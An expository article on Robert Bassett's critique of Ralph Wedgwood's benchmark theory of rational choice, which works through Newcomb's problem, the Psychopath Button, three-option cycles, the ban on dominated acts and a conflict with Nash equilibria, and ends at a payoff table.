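# Bassett's critique of Wedgwood's benchmark theory of decision

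## How benchmark theory chooses between two options

Benchmark theory (BT) is a philosophical theory of rational choice under uncertainty. The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood set it out in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, published in the journal Synthese online in 2011 and in print in 2013. The theory ranks an act by how far it exceeds or falls short of a standard of value, the benchmark, in each way the world might be. The name comes from *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes* (Briggs 2010), which discussed Wedgwood's proposal before it was published. In *A critique of benchmark theory*, Robert Bassett (2015) grants that BT picks the intuitively rational act in a number of cases, including some that its rivals get wrong, but argues that it constrains choice in ways that are unmotivated or untenable. He argues that the theory is inconsistent about whether a third option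 may affect the ranking of two others, objects to its ban on certain inferior acts, and constructs a counterexample. These arguments build on the rule for two options, which is simple enough to work by hand.

### Two older theories and Newcomb's problem

Wedgwood built benchmark theory (BT) from parts of two older theories. Both assign each act an expected value. To calculate it, you list the ways the world might be, multiply the act's value in each by a probability, and add the results.

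Wedgwood works with *states of nature*, which are ways the world might be that the agent is certain they cannot affect. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Decision Theory* shows why this restriction is needed. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he will pass the exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. His mistake is to treat passing as settled when studying affects it. Which questions the examiner chose last week is a state of nature for the student, but passing the exam is not.

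*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) weights each state by its probability on the assumption that you choose the act under evaluation. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) uses the plain, unconditional probability of the state. If V(A,S) is the value of act A in state S, the two theories tell you to maximize, respectively,

EDT: Σ P(S|A) × V(A,S)

CDT: Σ P(S) × V(A,S)

where Σ means "add up over all the states". If your choice tells you nothing about which state you are in, P(S|A) equals P(S) and the theories agree. They can come apart when the choice is evidence about something it does not cause.

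The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You face a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. You may take both, or only the opaque one. A being with a superb record of predicting choices has already predicted yours. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that you would take both.

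| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the predictor is perfect and value equals money, EDT values one-boxing at $1,000,000, because the million is certainly there given that you take one box. It values two-boxing at $1,000, because the opaque box is certainly empty given that you take both. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing. CDT instead uses your unconditional probability p that the million is there. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is.

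CDT's verdict here matches a simpler principle. One act *strictly dominates* another if it is better in every state, and *weakly dominates* it if it is never worse and sometimes better. Two-boxing strictly dominates one-boxing. (That depends on using states of nature. If you relabel the columns "prediction right" and "prediction wrong", neither row is better throughout, but whether the prediction is right is partly up to you.)

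The conflict can arise even when the predictor is far from perfect. Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (2020) gives a version in which the predictor is right 51% of the time and the visible prize is $10,000. EDT still recommends leaving that prize behind, because the expected payoff is $510,000 for leaving it and $500,000 for taking it.

People have disagreed about this case from the start. Benford (2010), who wrote several papers with Newcomb, reports that Newcomb himself would have taken only the one box, and quotes Nozick's observation that people "seem to divide almost evenly on the problem". Wedgwood is a two-boxer. He takes it as given that leaving the $1,000 behind is foolish, and he designs BT to recommend taking both boxes. A committed one-boxer will think BT gets this case wrong, and its treatment of other cases is unlikely to change their mind.

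### The Psychopath Button

If two-boxing were the only thing to get right, CDT would do. The trouble comes from a case that Andy Egan published in 2007. You can press a button that kills all psychopaths. You would like a world without psychopaths, unless you are one yourself, in which case you would much rather live. You are virtually certain that only a psychopath would press, and that your not pressing would show you are not one. Whether you are a psychopath is beyond your control. The draft of Wedgwood's paper that is openly available puts numbers on it:

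| | You are a psychopath | You are not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 | +10 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

Let p now be your unconditional probability of being a psychopath. On CDT, the expected value of pressing is −90p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − 100p, and the value of refraining is 0. CDT therefore recommends pressing whenever p is below 0.1. Suppose you are 95% confident that you are not a psychopath. Pressing then has an expected value of +5, so CDT seems to recommend it, even though you are sure that anyone who presses the button dies. Egan and Wedgwood both think you should not press. EDT also recommends refraining, since it compares −90 with 0, but Wedgwood has already rejected EDT because of Newcomb's problem.

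Before Egan wrote, Richard Jeffrey, the main architect of EDT, had proposed a repair, which was to require that a rational choice be *ratifiable*. An option is ratifiable if, on the assumption that you have chosen it, it still looks at least as good as every alternative. Two-boxing passes this test because, if you assume you have chosen both boxes, you expect $1,000, and switching to one box would get you nothing. One-boxing fails because, if you assume you have chosen it, you would expect to get $1,000 more by taking both. In the Psychopath Button, however, neither act is ratifiable. If you assume you press, you are a psychopath and refraining looks better by 90, but if you assume you refrain, you are not a psychopath and pressing looks better by 10. If ratifiability were a requirement, you would therefore have no rational choice. Wedgwood allows that some cases may be paradoxical in this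 way, but he denies that this is one of them, because refraining seems plainly rational.

Philosophers disagree about whether the case counts against CDT. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if the familiar Newcomb cases do not refute CDT, then Egan's do not either. Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)* (2021), thinks the objection misdescribes what CDT recommends. An agent who can observe her own deliberation cannot hold p fixed, because becoming more inclined to press gives her evidence that she is a psychopath, which makes pressing look worse. Becoming less inclined to press has the opposite effect. Her inclinations are stable only when she is undecided, 90% inclined to refrain and 10% inclined to press. She is then 10% confident that she is a psychopath, and both acts have an expected value of 0. Wedgwood holds that deliberation should instead settle on an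 option, and anyone content with principled indecision has less need of BT.

### Why conditional probabilities, and why comparisons within a state

Wedgwood takes the probabilities from EDT and a feature of its values from CDT, and he argues separately for each borrowing.

Wedgwood's case for conditional probabilities starts with belief. The proposition "It is raining and I don't believe that it is raining" could well be true, and your evidence could make it nearly certain. Yet you should not believe it, because you would then believe that it is raining, which would make the second half false. Wedgwood concludes that the probability that should guide you in believing something is its probability on the assumption that you believe it. Similarly, he thinks you should be guided in choosing an act by probabilities on the assumption that you choose it.

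The analogy is imperfect because believing the rain proposition *makes* it false, whereas pressing the button only indicates that you were a psychopath all along. A defender of CDT can therefore accept the verdict about rain and explain it causally, by saying that if you were to believe the proposition, it would not be true. Wedgwood anticipates this reply in a note. He answers that the probabilities of such "if I were to" conditionals need not add up as probabilities should, a result he credits to David Lewis, so the causal explanation fits badly with the idea that rational confidence obeys the probability calculus. That is a technical reason for preferring his explanation, but it does not address the difference between causing something and indicating it, which a causal decision theorist will say is the whole issue.

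The other borrowing, which gives the paper its title, comes from Tolkien's *The Fellowship of the Ring*. Frodo wishes that the troubles of his age had not come in his lifetime. Gandalf replies that everyone who sees such times wishes the same, but that all they have to decide is "what to do with the time that is given us." Wedgwood reads "the time that is given us" as the state of nature you are actually in. You can't change that state, so whether it is nice or nasty doesn't matter to your decision. From this he draws *Gandalf's principle*, that an act's merit in a state depends only on how it compares with the other acts in the same state.

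According to Gandalf's principle, the one-boxer's mistake is to compare $1,000,000 in one state with $1,000 in another. Most of that gap is a difference between the states, which no choice affects. Subtracting $1,000,000 from both entries in the left-hand column of the Newcomb table leaves $0 for one box and $1,000 for two in each column. The comparisons within each state are the same as before, but EDT now recommends two boxes. CDT's ranking stays the same, because the subtraction lowers the value of both acts by the same amount, p times $1,000,000. CDT therefore obeys Gandalf's principle, as Wedgwood points out. He compares it to a utilitarian ranking policies for a fixed population, who needs to know how much each person gains or loses under each policy but not how well off anyone was to begin with.

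Gallow distinguishes between the news an act gives you about how good a world you are in and the news it gives you about how much good the act itself would do there. EDT responds to both kinds of news, and CDT ignores both. Wedgwood wants a rule that responds only to the second kind.

### The rule

Take two acts, A and B. In each state S, average their values. The result is the *benchmark*, b(S). Subtract it from each act's value in that state, which leaves the act's *comparative value* there. Then weight A's comparative values by the probabilities of the states given A, and B's by their probabilities given B, and add up. The total is an act's *expected comparative value*:

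ECV(A) = Σ P(S|A) × [V(A,S) − b(S)]

BT says to choose an act whose ECV is at least as high as its rival's.

In Newcomb's problem, the benchmark is $1,000,500 if the million is there and $500 if it is not. Two-boxing beats the benchmark by $500 in both states, and one-boxing falls short of it by $500 in both. Because each act's comparative value is the same in both states, two-boxing has an ECV of +500 and one-boxing has an ECV of −500, however accurate the predictor is. BT therefore recommends taking both boxes.

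The Psychopath Button is where the probabilities matter:

| | You are a psychopath | You are not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | −45 | +5 |
| Press: comparative value | −45 | +5 |
| Refrain: comparative value | +45 | −5 |

If the link between pressing and psychopathy is perfect, pressing puts all the weight on the left-hand column and has an ECV of −45. Refraining puts all the weight on the right-hand column and has an ECV of −5, so BT recommends refraining.

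Both totals are negative. With two options, an act's ECV is half the margin by which it beats its rival on the assumption that you have chosen it, so a negative ECV means that the act is not ratifiable. Both acts therefore fail Jeffrey's test, which does not measure how badly they fail. BT does, and it picks the act with the smaller shortfall.

Wedgwood puts the benchmark halfway between the best and worst values in a state because using either extreme can create a tie that ignores important differences between the acts. If you measure each act against the worst value, pressing and refraining both score 0 in the Psychopath Button, because each is the worse act in the state it indicates. They tie despite the obvious reason not to press. If you measure against the best value, you get the right answer here (−90 for pressing, −10 for refraining) but a tie in mirror-image cases. Suppose A is evidence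 for a state in which it beats B by 1, while B is evidence for a state in which it beats A by 100. Each act is the best one in the state it indicates, so both score 0, and the difference between 1 and 100 is ignored. The halfway benchmark takes into account how much an act wins by as well as how much it loses by.

### Where BT and CDT agree

A little algebra shows how close the two-option rule stays to CDT. Subtract ECV(B) from ECV(A), and the benchmarks drop out:

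ECV(A) − ECV(B) = Σ ½[P(S|A) + P(S|B)] × [V(A,S) − V(B,S)]

The right-hand side is what CDT would compute for an agent who thought herself equally likely to choose either act. So with two options, BT amounts to CDT with the probability of each act set to one half, whatever the agent actually believes she will do. In the Psychopath Button, this makes the probability that she is a psychopath one half, well above the 0.1 at which CDT stops favoring pressing the button.

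If the states are independent of the act, P(S|A) and P(S|B) both equal P(S), and the formula reduces to CDT's. This covers nearly all ordinary decisions, and it holds for any number of options and any benchmark, since the benchmark then takes the same amount off every act's total. If A strictly dominates B, every difference V(A,S) − V(B,S) is positive, so the sum is positive whatever the probabilities are. Weak dominance gives the same result provided that at least one of the two acts leaves some probability on a state where A is better. This guarantee about dominance no longer holds when there is a third option, and much of Bassett's critique relies on such cases.

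### Raising the prize

BT was supposed to explain why you should not press. Schwarz (2013), in *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory*, tests this explanation by changing one payoff. In the new version, you care more about ridding the world of psychopaths, so pressing when you are not one is worth +100 instead of +10. Everything else stays the same, including your certainty that only a psychopath would press.

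The benchmark in the right-hand column rises from 5 to 50. Pressing still has an ECV of −45, but refraining now has −50, so BT recommends pressing. The recommendation changes when the prize exceeds 90, the size of the loss.

This is awkward, because pressing is still almost certain to kill you. You are as sure as before that you will never get the +100, because if you press, you are a psychopath and get −90, and if you refrain, you get 0. Schwarz says that, to the extent that he can see pressing as wrong, it is because pressing means certain death, and that reason is equally strong whether the prize is 10 or 100.

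Gandalf's principle supplies an answer. If you refrain, you are not a psychopath, and in that state you have passed up 100, which is more than the 90 a psychopath loses by pressing. A defender of BT can accept the new verdict on those grounds. But when Wedgwood states the intuition in the original case, he mentions only what happens to the person who presses, not what the person who refrains gives up. BT weighs both, and with a prize of 10 the second consideration was too small to change the verdict. Schwarz has no firm intuition against pressing and thinks CDT handles the case correctly, so the variant is not a problem for him. It is a problem for people who share Egan's judgment on the grounds that pressing means death, and BT was designed to satisfy those people.

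## Three or more options and the charge of inconsistency

With two options, the average of their values is a natural benchmark. The obvious extension to three or more is to average the values of all the options. Wedgwood considers this first and rejects it, because in any real situation you have far more options than you would ever think about.

### Averaging over every option

His example has two boxes, Left and Right, and you must take exactly one. A reliable predictor has filled them according to which one she expected you to take.

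| | Left predicted | Right predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | $100 | $1,000 |
| Take Right | $120 | $500 |

If these are the only options, the benchmark is $110 when she predicted Left and $750 when she predicted Right. If we treat her as infallible, Left has an ECV of −10 and Right has an ECV of −250, so BT recommends Left. EDT recommends Right, because $500 is more than $100. Wedgwood thinks taking Right would be another case of choosing an act for the good news it brings, though he reports that many of the philosophers he asked disagree.

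You could also do something dreadful instead, such as committing a crime that is certain to get you arrested, or giving all your money to the politician you most despise. Wedgwood holds that the mere availability of such acts should not affect which box you take. But if the benchmark averages over them as well, it does. He shows this by stipulating some comparative values on which Right overtakes Left. A general formula, which is not in his paper, shows how little it takes. Suppose there are n dreadful options, each worth the same amount d in both states. The benchmark is then (220 + nd)/(n + 2) if the predictor expected Left and (1,500 + nd)/(n + 2) if she expected Right. Subtracting these from $100 and $500 gives the two ECVs, and the difference between them is

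ECV(Right) − ECV(Left) = 400 − 1280/(n + 2)

With no dreadful options, Left is ahead by 240. One dreadful option cuts its lead to about 27, and two put Right ahead by 80. As n grows, Right's lead approaches 400, the gap between the boxes according to EDT.

The amount d has dropped out, so it makes no difference how bad the extra options are, as long as each is worth the same in both states. The benchmark is supposed to subtract whatever makes one state better than another, but every option of this kind pulls the two states' benchmarks closer together. With enough of them, BT subtracts almost none of the difference between the states and turns into EDT.

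Adding a single option to Newcomb's problem is enough to make BT recommend one-boxing. When you can also walk away with nothing, the benchmark becomes $667,000 if the million is there and about $333 if it is not. One-boxing then has an ECV of 333,000, and two-boxing has an ECV of about 667.

### Wedgwood's repairs

One way to keep dreadful options from mattering is to use the best value in each state as the benchmark. An act's shortfall from that value is what economists call *regret*, and the rule is to minimize expected regret. Dreadful options are never the best, so adding them doesn't change the benchmark, and Left still falls short by $20 and Right by $500. Measuring against the worst value instead gives what Wedgwood calls *relief*, which is much more sensitive to dreadful options. A single option that is equally dreadful in both states sets the benchmark in both, and the ranking becomes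 the same as EDT's.

Regret would therefore solve the problem of the dreadful options by itself, but Wedgwood rejects it because of the ties described earlier. He wants a "reasonable benchmark" somewhere between the two extremes. *Tournament Decision Theory*, a paper that proposes a rival way of choosing among many options, objects that any choice of where to put the benchmark seems arbitrary.

Wedgwood's own solution is to calculate the benchmark only after excluding any option that you are virtually certain you will never choose and any option that another option at least weakly dominates. He thinks neither kind deserves to be taken seriously in deliberation. Crimes and ruinous donations are normally excluded for both reasons, and walking away from Newcomb's boxes is excluded because taking both boxes is better in either state.

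The certainty condition does not cover every case. In *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory*, Schwarz points out that we can simply describe an agent who is not certain she will avoid the dreadful option. Wedgwood also cannot assume that a rational agent is always certain she will avoid irrational acts, since she would then need to know which acts are irrational before applying the theory. The condition also makes the benchmark depend on what you expect yourself to do, whereas BT did not depend on such expectations in the two-option case. Two people with the same options and the same evidence about the states could therefore get different recommendations because one of them is more confident that she will choose rationally.

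The condition about dominated options is easier to apply, but whether Wedgwood is entitled to it is a separate dispute.

Once the excluded options are gone, Wedgwood suggests two ways to proceed. The simpler is to use the average value of the remaining options as the benchmark. The other is to eliminate options in rounds. In each round, you treat the average of every possible subset of the remaining options as a candidate benchmark, and discard any option that isn't best on at least one of them. You stop when you can discard nothing more, and all the options left are rational.

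As formulated in the draft, this second procedure does not preserve BT's verdict on the Psychopath Button. A subset can contain just one option, so the value of pressing is itself a candidate benchmark in each state. Against that benchmark, pressing scores 0 and refraining scores −10, so pressing comes out best and survives. Refraining also survives, so the procedure permits both. Requiring each subset to contain at least two options would restore the original verdict. Wedgwood offers both methods tentatively, to show that the problem may have a solution. His critics usually discuss the simple average.

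### The three-box cycle

Even when dreadful options are excluded, BT conflicts with the *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), a principle that many decision theorists accept. Under IIA, adding or removing a third option should not reverse the ranking of two others. If you should choose A when only A and B are available, adding C should not make B the option you should choose.

Wedgwood constructs a case to show that the conflict is unavoidable. You may take one of three boxes, and there are two states of nature:

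| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Box A | $0 | $900 |
| Box B | $2,000 | $0 |
| Box C | $0 | $1,800 |
| Probability given A or B | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Probability given C | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Suppose first that only A and B are available. The benchmarks are $1,000 and $450. A falls short by $1,000 in State 1 and beats the benchmark by $450 in State 2, so its ECV is 0.1 × (−1,000) + 0.9 × 450 = 305. The same method gives the other results:

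| Boxes available | ECVs | BT recommends |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A: 305, B: −305 | A |
| B and C | B: −710, C: −810 | B |
| A and C | A: −405, C: 45 | C |

In pairwise choices, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. When all three boxes are available, BT gives each one a score, and scores cannot form a cycle. The three-way ranking must therefore reverse at least one of the pairwise results, wherever you put the benchmark. Gallow gives another three-box cycle with different payoffs, so the problem does not depend on Wedgwood's numbers.

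C is as good as A in State 1 and better in State 2, so C weakly dominates A, and the exclusion rule removes A before you calculate the benchmark. Of the two remaining options, B has the higher ECV, at −710 to C's −810. If you averaged over all three boxes instead, A would come first with an ECV of about −67, C second with −510, and B last with about −677, so removing A moves B from last place to first.

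So BT with its exclusion rule recommends A when only A and B are available, and B when C is available too. You should not take C even when you can, yet adding it changes which of the other two the theory recommends. Wedgwood says his theory conflicts with IIA because the benchmark can change from one set of options to another. Here the conflict arises instead because the exclusion rule removes A when C is present, before any benchmark is set.

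Bassett corrects a related claim in the published version of Wedgwood's paper, that A wins among the three boxes wherever the benchmark is set. He lets the benchmark be a weighted average, with weight v on the best act in a state and weight w on the second best. In his labeling, B outranks A whenever

72w − 16v > 63

He describes the region where this holds as relatively small, and it requires w to be greater than 7/8. But the region includes a fairly natural benchmark, the median value in each state, which comes from putting all the weight on the second-best of three acts. Bassett relabels Wedgwood's acts, and his B appears to be the draft's C, since the draft's numbers produce the same inequality for C outranking A. The correction doesn't remove the conflict with IIA, because the cycle guarantees that conflict. Both the original claim and the correction also set aside the exclusion rule,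 which removes A at the start when applied to the draft's numbers.

### Does BT both accept and reject independence?

Bassett charges that BT, as it stands, is committed to both endorsing and rejecting IIA. Wedgwood excludes dreadful options because their presence should not affect what you choose, which sounds like an appeal to IIA. Two sections later he rejects IIA, because the central idea of BT is that an act's merit depends on how it compares with the other available options.

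Wedgwood addresses this tension in a note, where he says that the availability of "insane" options should not matter, while the availability of "sane" ones should. This is consistent, because IIA is a claim about every third option, and you can reject it while believing that some third options never matter. If Bassett's charge is that BT contradicts itself, this answers it.

Wedgwood's main argument against IIA does not support his exclusion of dreadful options, so the exclusion needs its own justification. He argues that choosing between A and B is a different situation from choosing among A, B and C. Nobody can be in both at once, and to guide a choice you only need a ranking for the situation you are in. But choosing between two boxes is also a different situation from choosing among two boxes and a crime. If that difference were enough to justify reversing a ranking, it would justify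 the reversal from Left to Right that led Wedgwood to exclude dreadful options.

In place of IIA, Wedgwood proposes that if you reason about only some of your available options, you should rank them as you would if you considered them all. BT satisfies this principle because the benchmark depends on the whole situation and stays fixed while you think about part of it. The list of excluded options must stay fixed too, or someone comparing only A and B would bring back A after it had been excluded. The principle prevents BT from giving you conflicting advice within a single decision, but it doesn't limit how much the advice can change when someone adds an option.

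Wedgwood also cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in 1993 that consistency alone does not require choices to obey IIA. In one of Sen's examples, a person would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The guest is consistent, because the offer of cocaine reveals something about the host. Adding Box C reveals nothing similar, since the contents of A and B and the probabilities given each choice are the same whether or not C is available. Sen's example shows that IIA has exceptions, but it doesn't explain why the case with Box C should be one of them.

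When the states are independent of your choice, BT agrees with CDT, so a third option cannot reverse the ranking of two others. Reversals occur only when your choice is evidence about the state, so a defender of BT might suggest that IIA is false in such cases. Bassett replies that this begs the question because, as far as he can see, Wedgwood's only reason for thinking that IIA fails in those cases is that BT conflicts with it.

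This is a fair criticism of Wedgwood's argument, but a proof in *Tournament Decision Theory* provides a reason that does not presuppose BT. Suppose a theory scores each option using expected values calculated on the assumption that you choose one option or another. IIA then requires the comparison between A and B to depend on only four numbers: the values of A and B given that you choose A, and their values given that you choose B. Now add an option C such that the values of A and C given that you choose A, and their values given that you choose C, are all equal. Nothing favors either one, so they tie, and C must compare with B exactly as A does. Yet C's value given B can be quite different from A's value given B, and B's value given C can be quite different from its value given A, so none of these numbers can affect the result. That leaves only A's value given A and B's value given B, which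 are EDT's expected values.

So if you think conditional probabilities should guide choice, and you also think you should take both of Newcomb's boxes, you have to give up IIA or stop giving each option a single score. Wedgwood argues for conditional probabilities on separate grounds, so he can use this result without circularity. The proof does not apply to CDT, which uses unconditional probabilities. It also does not settle which violations of IIA are acceptable. *Tournament Decision Theory* accepts some violations itself, but treats it as a plausible constraint that adding an option you should not choose never affects which of the others you may choose. BT violates that constraint in the three-box case, even with the exclusion rule.

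Schwarz likewise agrees with Wedgwood that a new option can sometimes change the ranking of two others, and objects only to cases where it clearly shouldn't. In one of his cases, the Psychopath Button comes with a third option, worth −210 if you are a psychopath and −10 if you are not. Choosing it gives no evidence about whether you are a psychopath. Averaging over all three options gives pressing an ECV of +10 and refraining an ECV of 0, so BT recommends pressing. The exclusion rule prevents this, because refraining dominates the new option. But Schwarz cites Briggs's point that the rule stops helping if you add a further state, with negligible probability, in which the new option does best. No option then dominates the new one, though it still seems irrelevant to whether you should press.

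BT therefore lacks a criterion for which options may affect the ranking of others. Its two conditions are an attempt at one, but they also fail a weaker test than IIA. Gallow calls one option a *clone* of another if they are identical in every respect you care about, and he holds that adding a clone should not affect your preferences among the other options. Suppose the Psychopath Button comes with ten identical buttons instead of one. None of the eleven options dominates another, and you need not be certain that you will avoid any of them, so all eleven count. The benchmark is about −81.8 if you are a psychopath and +9.1 if you are not. Pressing a button has an ECV of about −8.2 and refraining about −9.1, so BT recommends pressing. A defender could insist that the ten buttons are one option, but would then need a rule for when two acts count as the same option, and BT does not include one.

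## The ban on dominated options and the counterexamples

Wedgwood introduced his ban on dominated options to keep dreadful acts from affecting the benchmark. BT also needs the ban for a more basic reason, which is that with three or more options, a benchmark that averages over all of them can make BT recommend an act that is certain to leave you worse off than another available act.

### Why BT needs the ban

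*Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory* contains a case of this kind. You can press a red button, press a green button, or press neither. Your duplicate twin has the same choice in a separate room, and you are confident that she will do whatever you do. You cannot affect her choice, so it is the state of nature.

| | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
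| Press red | $5 | $30 | $200 |
| Press green | $55 | $0 | $40 |
| Press neither | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| Benchmark | $40 | $30 | $100 |

If we treat the match as certain, each act counts only in the column where your twin does the same thing. Red falls short of the benchmark by $35, green by $30 and pressing neither button by $40, so BT recommends green. But pressing neither pays $60 for certain, and green never pays more than $55.

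BT goes wrong here because of the $200. If you and your twin both press neither, you miss the $200 that red would have paid, and that $200 raises the benchmark in that column to $100. This might be a reason to press red, but it is no reason to press green, which would have paid only $40 there.

The ban removes green and leaves red and neither. BT then recommends red, although Schwarz does not calculate this. The benchmark is now $32.50 if your twin presses red and $130 if she presses neither, so red has an ECV of −27.5 and neither has an ECV of −70. If you press red, you will almost certainly get $5, whereas pressing neither would guarantee you $60.

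A defender of BT can appeal to Gandalf's principle again. If you take the $60, your twin has pressed neither, and you have passed up an extra $140, whereas pressing red costs you only $55. CDT doesn't clearly recommend the $60 either. Without green, it recommends red as long as you are less than about 72% confident that your twin will press red, so an agent who keeps track of her own inclinations won't settle on either option. Of the three theories, only EDT clearly recommends the $60. I would therefore put less weight on this verdict than on the recommendation of green, which nobody should accept.

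So the ban prevents BT's worst recommendation. But Schwarz asks what entitles Wedgwood to exclude green when BT's own principles rank it first. Excluding dominated acts at the start would be harmless if BT never recommended them, but it sometimes does, and in those cases the ban overrides BT's own ranking.

Bassett also points out that Wedgwood ignores the ban when discussing Newcomb's problem. Two-boxing dominates one-boxing, so the official theory leaves you with only one option. The verdict is still to two-box, but the ban settles it before BT is used to calculate any scores. Wedgwood also can't simply assume that dominated acts are irrational, since EDT recommends one-boxing and many philosophers agree.

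### Wedgwood's defense

Wedgwood credits Briggs and Brian Hedden with pointing out that he has to exclude dominated options. He denies that this is ad hoc, arguing that if B dominates A, A loses any pairwise comparison with B, wherever the benchmark lies and whatever the probabilities are, provided none is zero.

This is true if the benchmark in each state lies between the values of A and B. A then never scores above zero, and B never scores below it. But a third option can move the benchmark outside that range. In the twin case, the benchmark of $100 in the right-hand column is higher than what "green" or "neither" pays there, which is how "green" ranks higher.

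The defense therefore shows only that you should not choose A when A and B are your only options. To extend the ban to larger sets of options, Wedgwood needs to assume that an act that loses to another in a two-way choice also loses to it when more options are available. That is an instance of IIA, which he rejects. His substitute principle is that you should rank some of your options as you would if you considered them all. This doesn't help, because it means keeping the benchmark for all three options, and green beats neither of the other two on that benchmark.

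Bassett complains more broadly that the requirement to exclude weakly dominated acts lacks motivation. He allows in a note that excluding strictly dominated acts will be easier to motivate independently. If B strictly dominates A, you know before you choose that B would turn out better, whichever state you are in. Wedgwood holds that the objectively right choice is one that is at least as good as any other in the actual state, so you already know that A is not objectively right.

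If B is only weakly dominant, you know that it won't turn out worse, but it may not turn out better. If the states in which B is better have zero probability, you have no practical reason to prefer it. Wedgwood's argument excludes such cases by requiring non-zero probabilities, but the ban itself has no such requirement. The omission matters because his own tables for Newcomb's problem and the Psychopath Button contain zeros.

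Even the strict principle has critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a 2019 paper by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells that argues against a principle of causal dominance.

Wedgwood could instead treat dominance as a basic requirement that needs no support from BT. Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, defends a view of this sort. He argues that an agent who only wants to choose well from the options she actually has need not care about consistency across hypothetical sets of options, and that any decision rule should count as rational if it respects weak and stochastic dominance. (One act stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some.)

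This would let Wedgwood keep dominance while rejecting IIA, but he could accept only part of it. Given the conditional probabilities that BT uses, one-boxing stochastically dominates two-boxing, because one-boxing is certain to yield $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. Wedgwood would have to explain why weak dominance is a basic requirement and stochastic dominance, calculated with his own probabilities, is not.

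### Nearly dominated options

Suppose we grant the ban. It still doesn't exclude every option that it seems meant to exclude. Recall the extra option X in the Psychopath Button, which is worse than refraining whether or not you are a psychopath, and which makes BT recommend pressing if it counts toward the benchmark. The ban removes X, but not if we add the kind of state that Briggs proposed, a very improbable one in which X is best. Schwarz reports the point without numbers, but a table shows how little it takes:

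| | You are a psychopath | You are not a psychopath | Improbable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 | +10 | 0 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X | −210 | −10 | v |

In this example, the improbable state has a probability of one in a million whatever you do. If v is 0, refraining dominates X, so BT excludes X and recommends refraining, which has an ECV of about −5, compared with about −45 for pressing. If v is 0.01, nothing dominates X, so BT includes it when setting the benchmark. The benchmark then falls to −100 if you are a psychopath and 0 if you are not, and BT recommends pressing, which now has an ECV of about +10, compared with about 0 for refraining.

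So under BT, you should now press a button that you expect to kill you, because a third option is worth a hundredth of a unit more in a state that almost certainly isn't actual. X is not a plausible choice in either version, since its ECV is no higher than about −10. The numbers are illustrative, and any small positive v would give the same result.

The natural repair is to extend the ban to nearly dominated options, but this might exclude every option. The original ban can never do that when you have finitely many options, because at least one of them is always undominated. Bassett notes that in a choice between two acts, however, both can be nearly dominated, even though they cannot each be better than the other.

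The Psychopath Button shows how this could happen. An act counts as nearly dominated here if, assuming you choose it, some alternative is almost certainly better. Both acts are nearly dominated, for the same reason that neither is ratifiable. The extended ban would therefore exclude both, the same result that led Wedgwood to reject ratifiability as a requirement.

Measuring near-dominance by unconditional probabilities avoids that result. But if you are 99.9% confident that you are not a psychopath, pressing is almost certainly better by that measure, so the ban would exclude refraining and give the verdict BT was designed to avoid.

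A reviewer of Bassett's paper found it implausible that every act in a decision problem could be irrational. Bassett isn't sure. If someone can name any number and receive that many dollars, they have infinitely many options, each worse than some other, and he doesn't find it unreasonable to call every choice irrational. But he adds that if the reviewer is right, the case for thinking it can be rational to choose a nearly dominated act is stronger. Wedgwood would then need to explain why removing a one-in-a-million state should make the same choice irrational.

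### The conflict with game theory

Bassett also argues that the ban may conflict with traditional game theory. The main concept in that theory is a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. A simple game shows the conflict. Row chooses Up or Down, Column chooses Left or Right, and each cell gives Row's payoff and then Column's.

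| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

(Up, Left) is an equilibrium. So is (Down, Right), because if Column plays Right, Row gets 0 either way, and if Row plays Down, Column gets 0 either way. But Up weakly dominates Down, so BT forbids Row from playing Down, her part in the second equilibrium.

Suppose Row is certain that Column will play Right, whatever she does. EDT and CDT both value Up and Down at 0 and permit either. BT's formula also gives both acts an ECV of 0, so without the ban BT would permit either too. Because the ban rules out Down, BT's agreement with EDT and CDT when the states are independent of the act is not quite complete. Bassett observes that Briggs's proof of this agreement assumes that no weakly dominated acts have been excluded beforehand.

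Bassett concedes that the ban never eliminates every equilibrium of a finite game. His proof starts by deleting a strategy that another strategy weakly dominates. By Nash's theorem, the smaller game has an equilibrium. No player can gain by switching from this equilibrium to the deleted strategy, because the strategy that dominated it is still available and does at least as well, and switching to that strategy brings no gain either. The equilibrium of the smaller game is therefore also an equilibrium of the original one. The same argument applies to each further deletion.

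This result depends on allowing players to randomize. *Weak Dominance and Never Best Responses*, a chapter of lecture notes on game theory, gives an example in which two players each choose heads, tails or edge. If either player chooses edge, both lose 1. Otherwise, one player wins 1 from the other if their choices match and loses 1 if they don't. The only equilibrium without randomizing is for both to choose edge, but heads weakly dominates edge for each player. Once edge is removed, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose between heads and tails at random. BT could recommend that only if randomizing were an option.

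How bad is it to lose an equilibrium? In the first game, it does no harm, since two players who follow the ban will play (Up, Left) and get 1 each instead of 0. But changing the payoffs makes the ban costly:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 10, 0 |
| Down | 0, 10 | 10, 10 |

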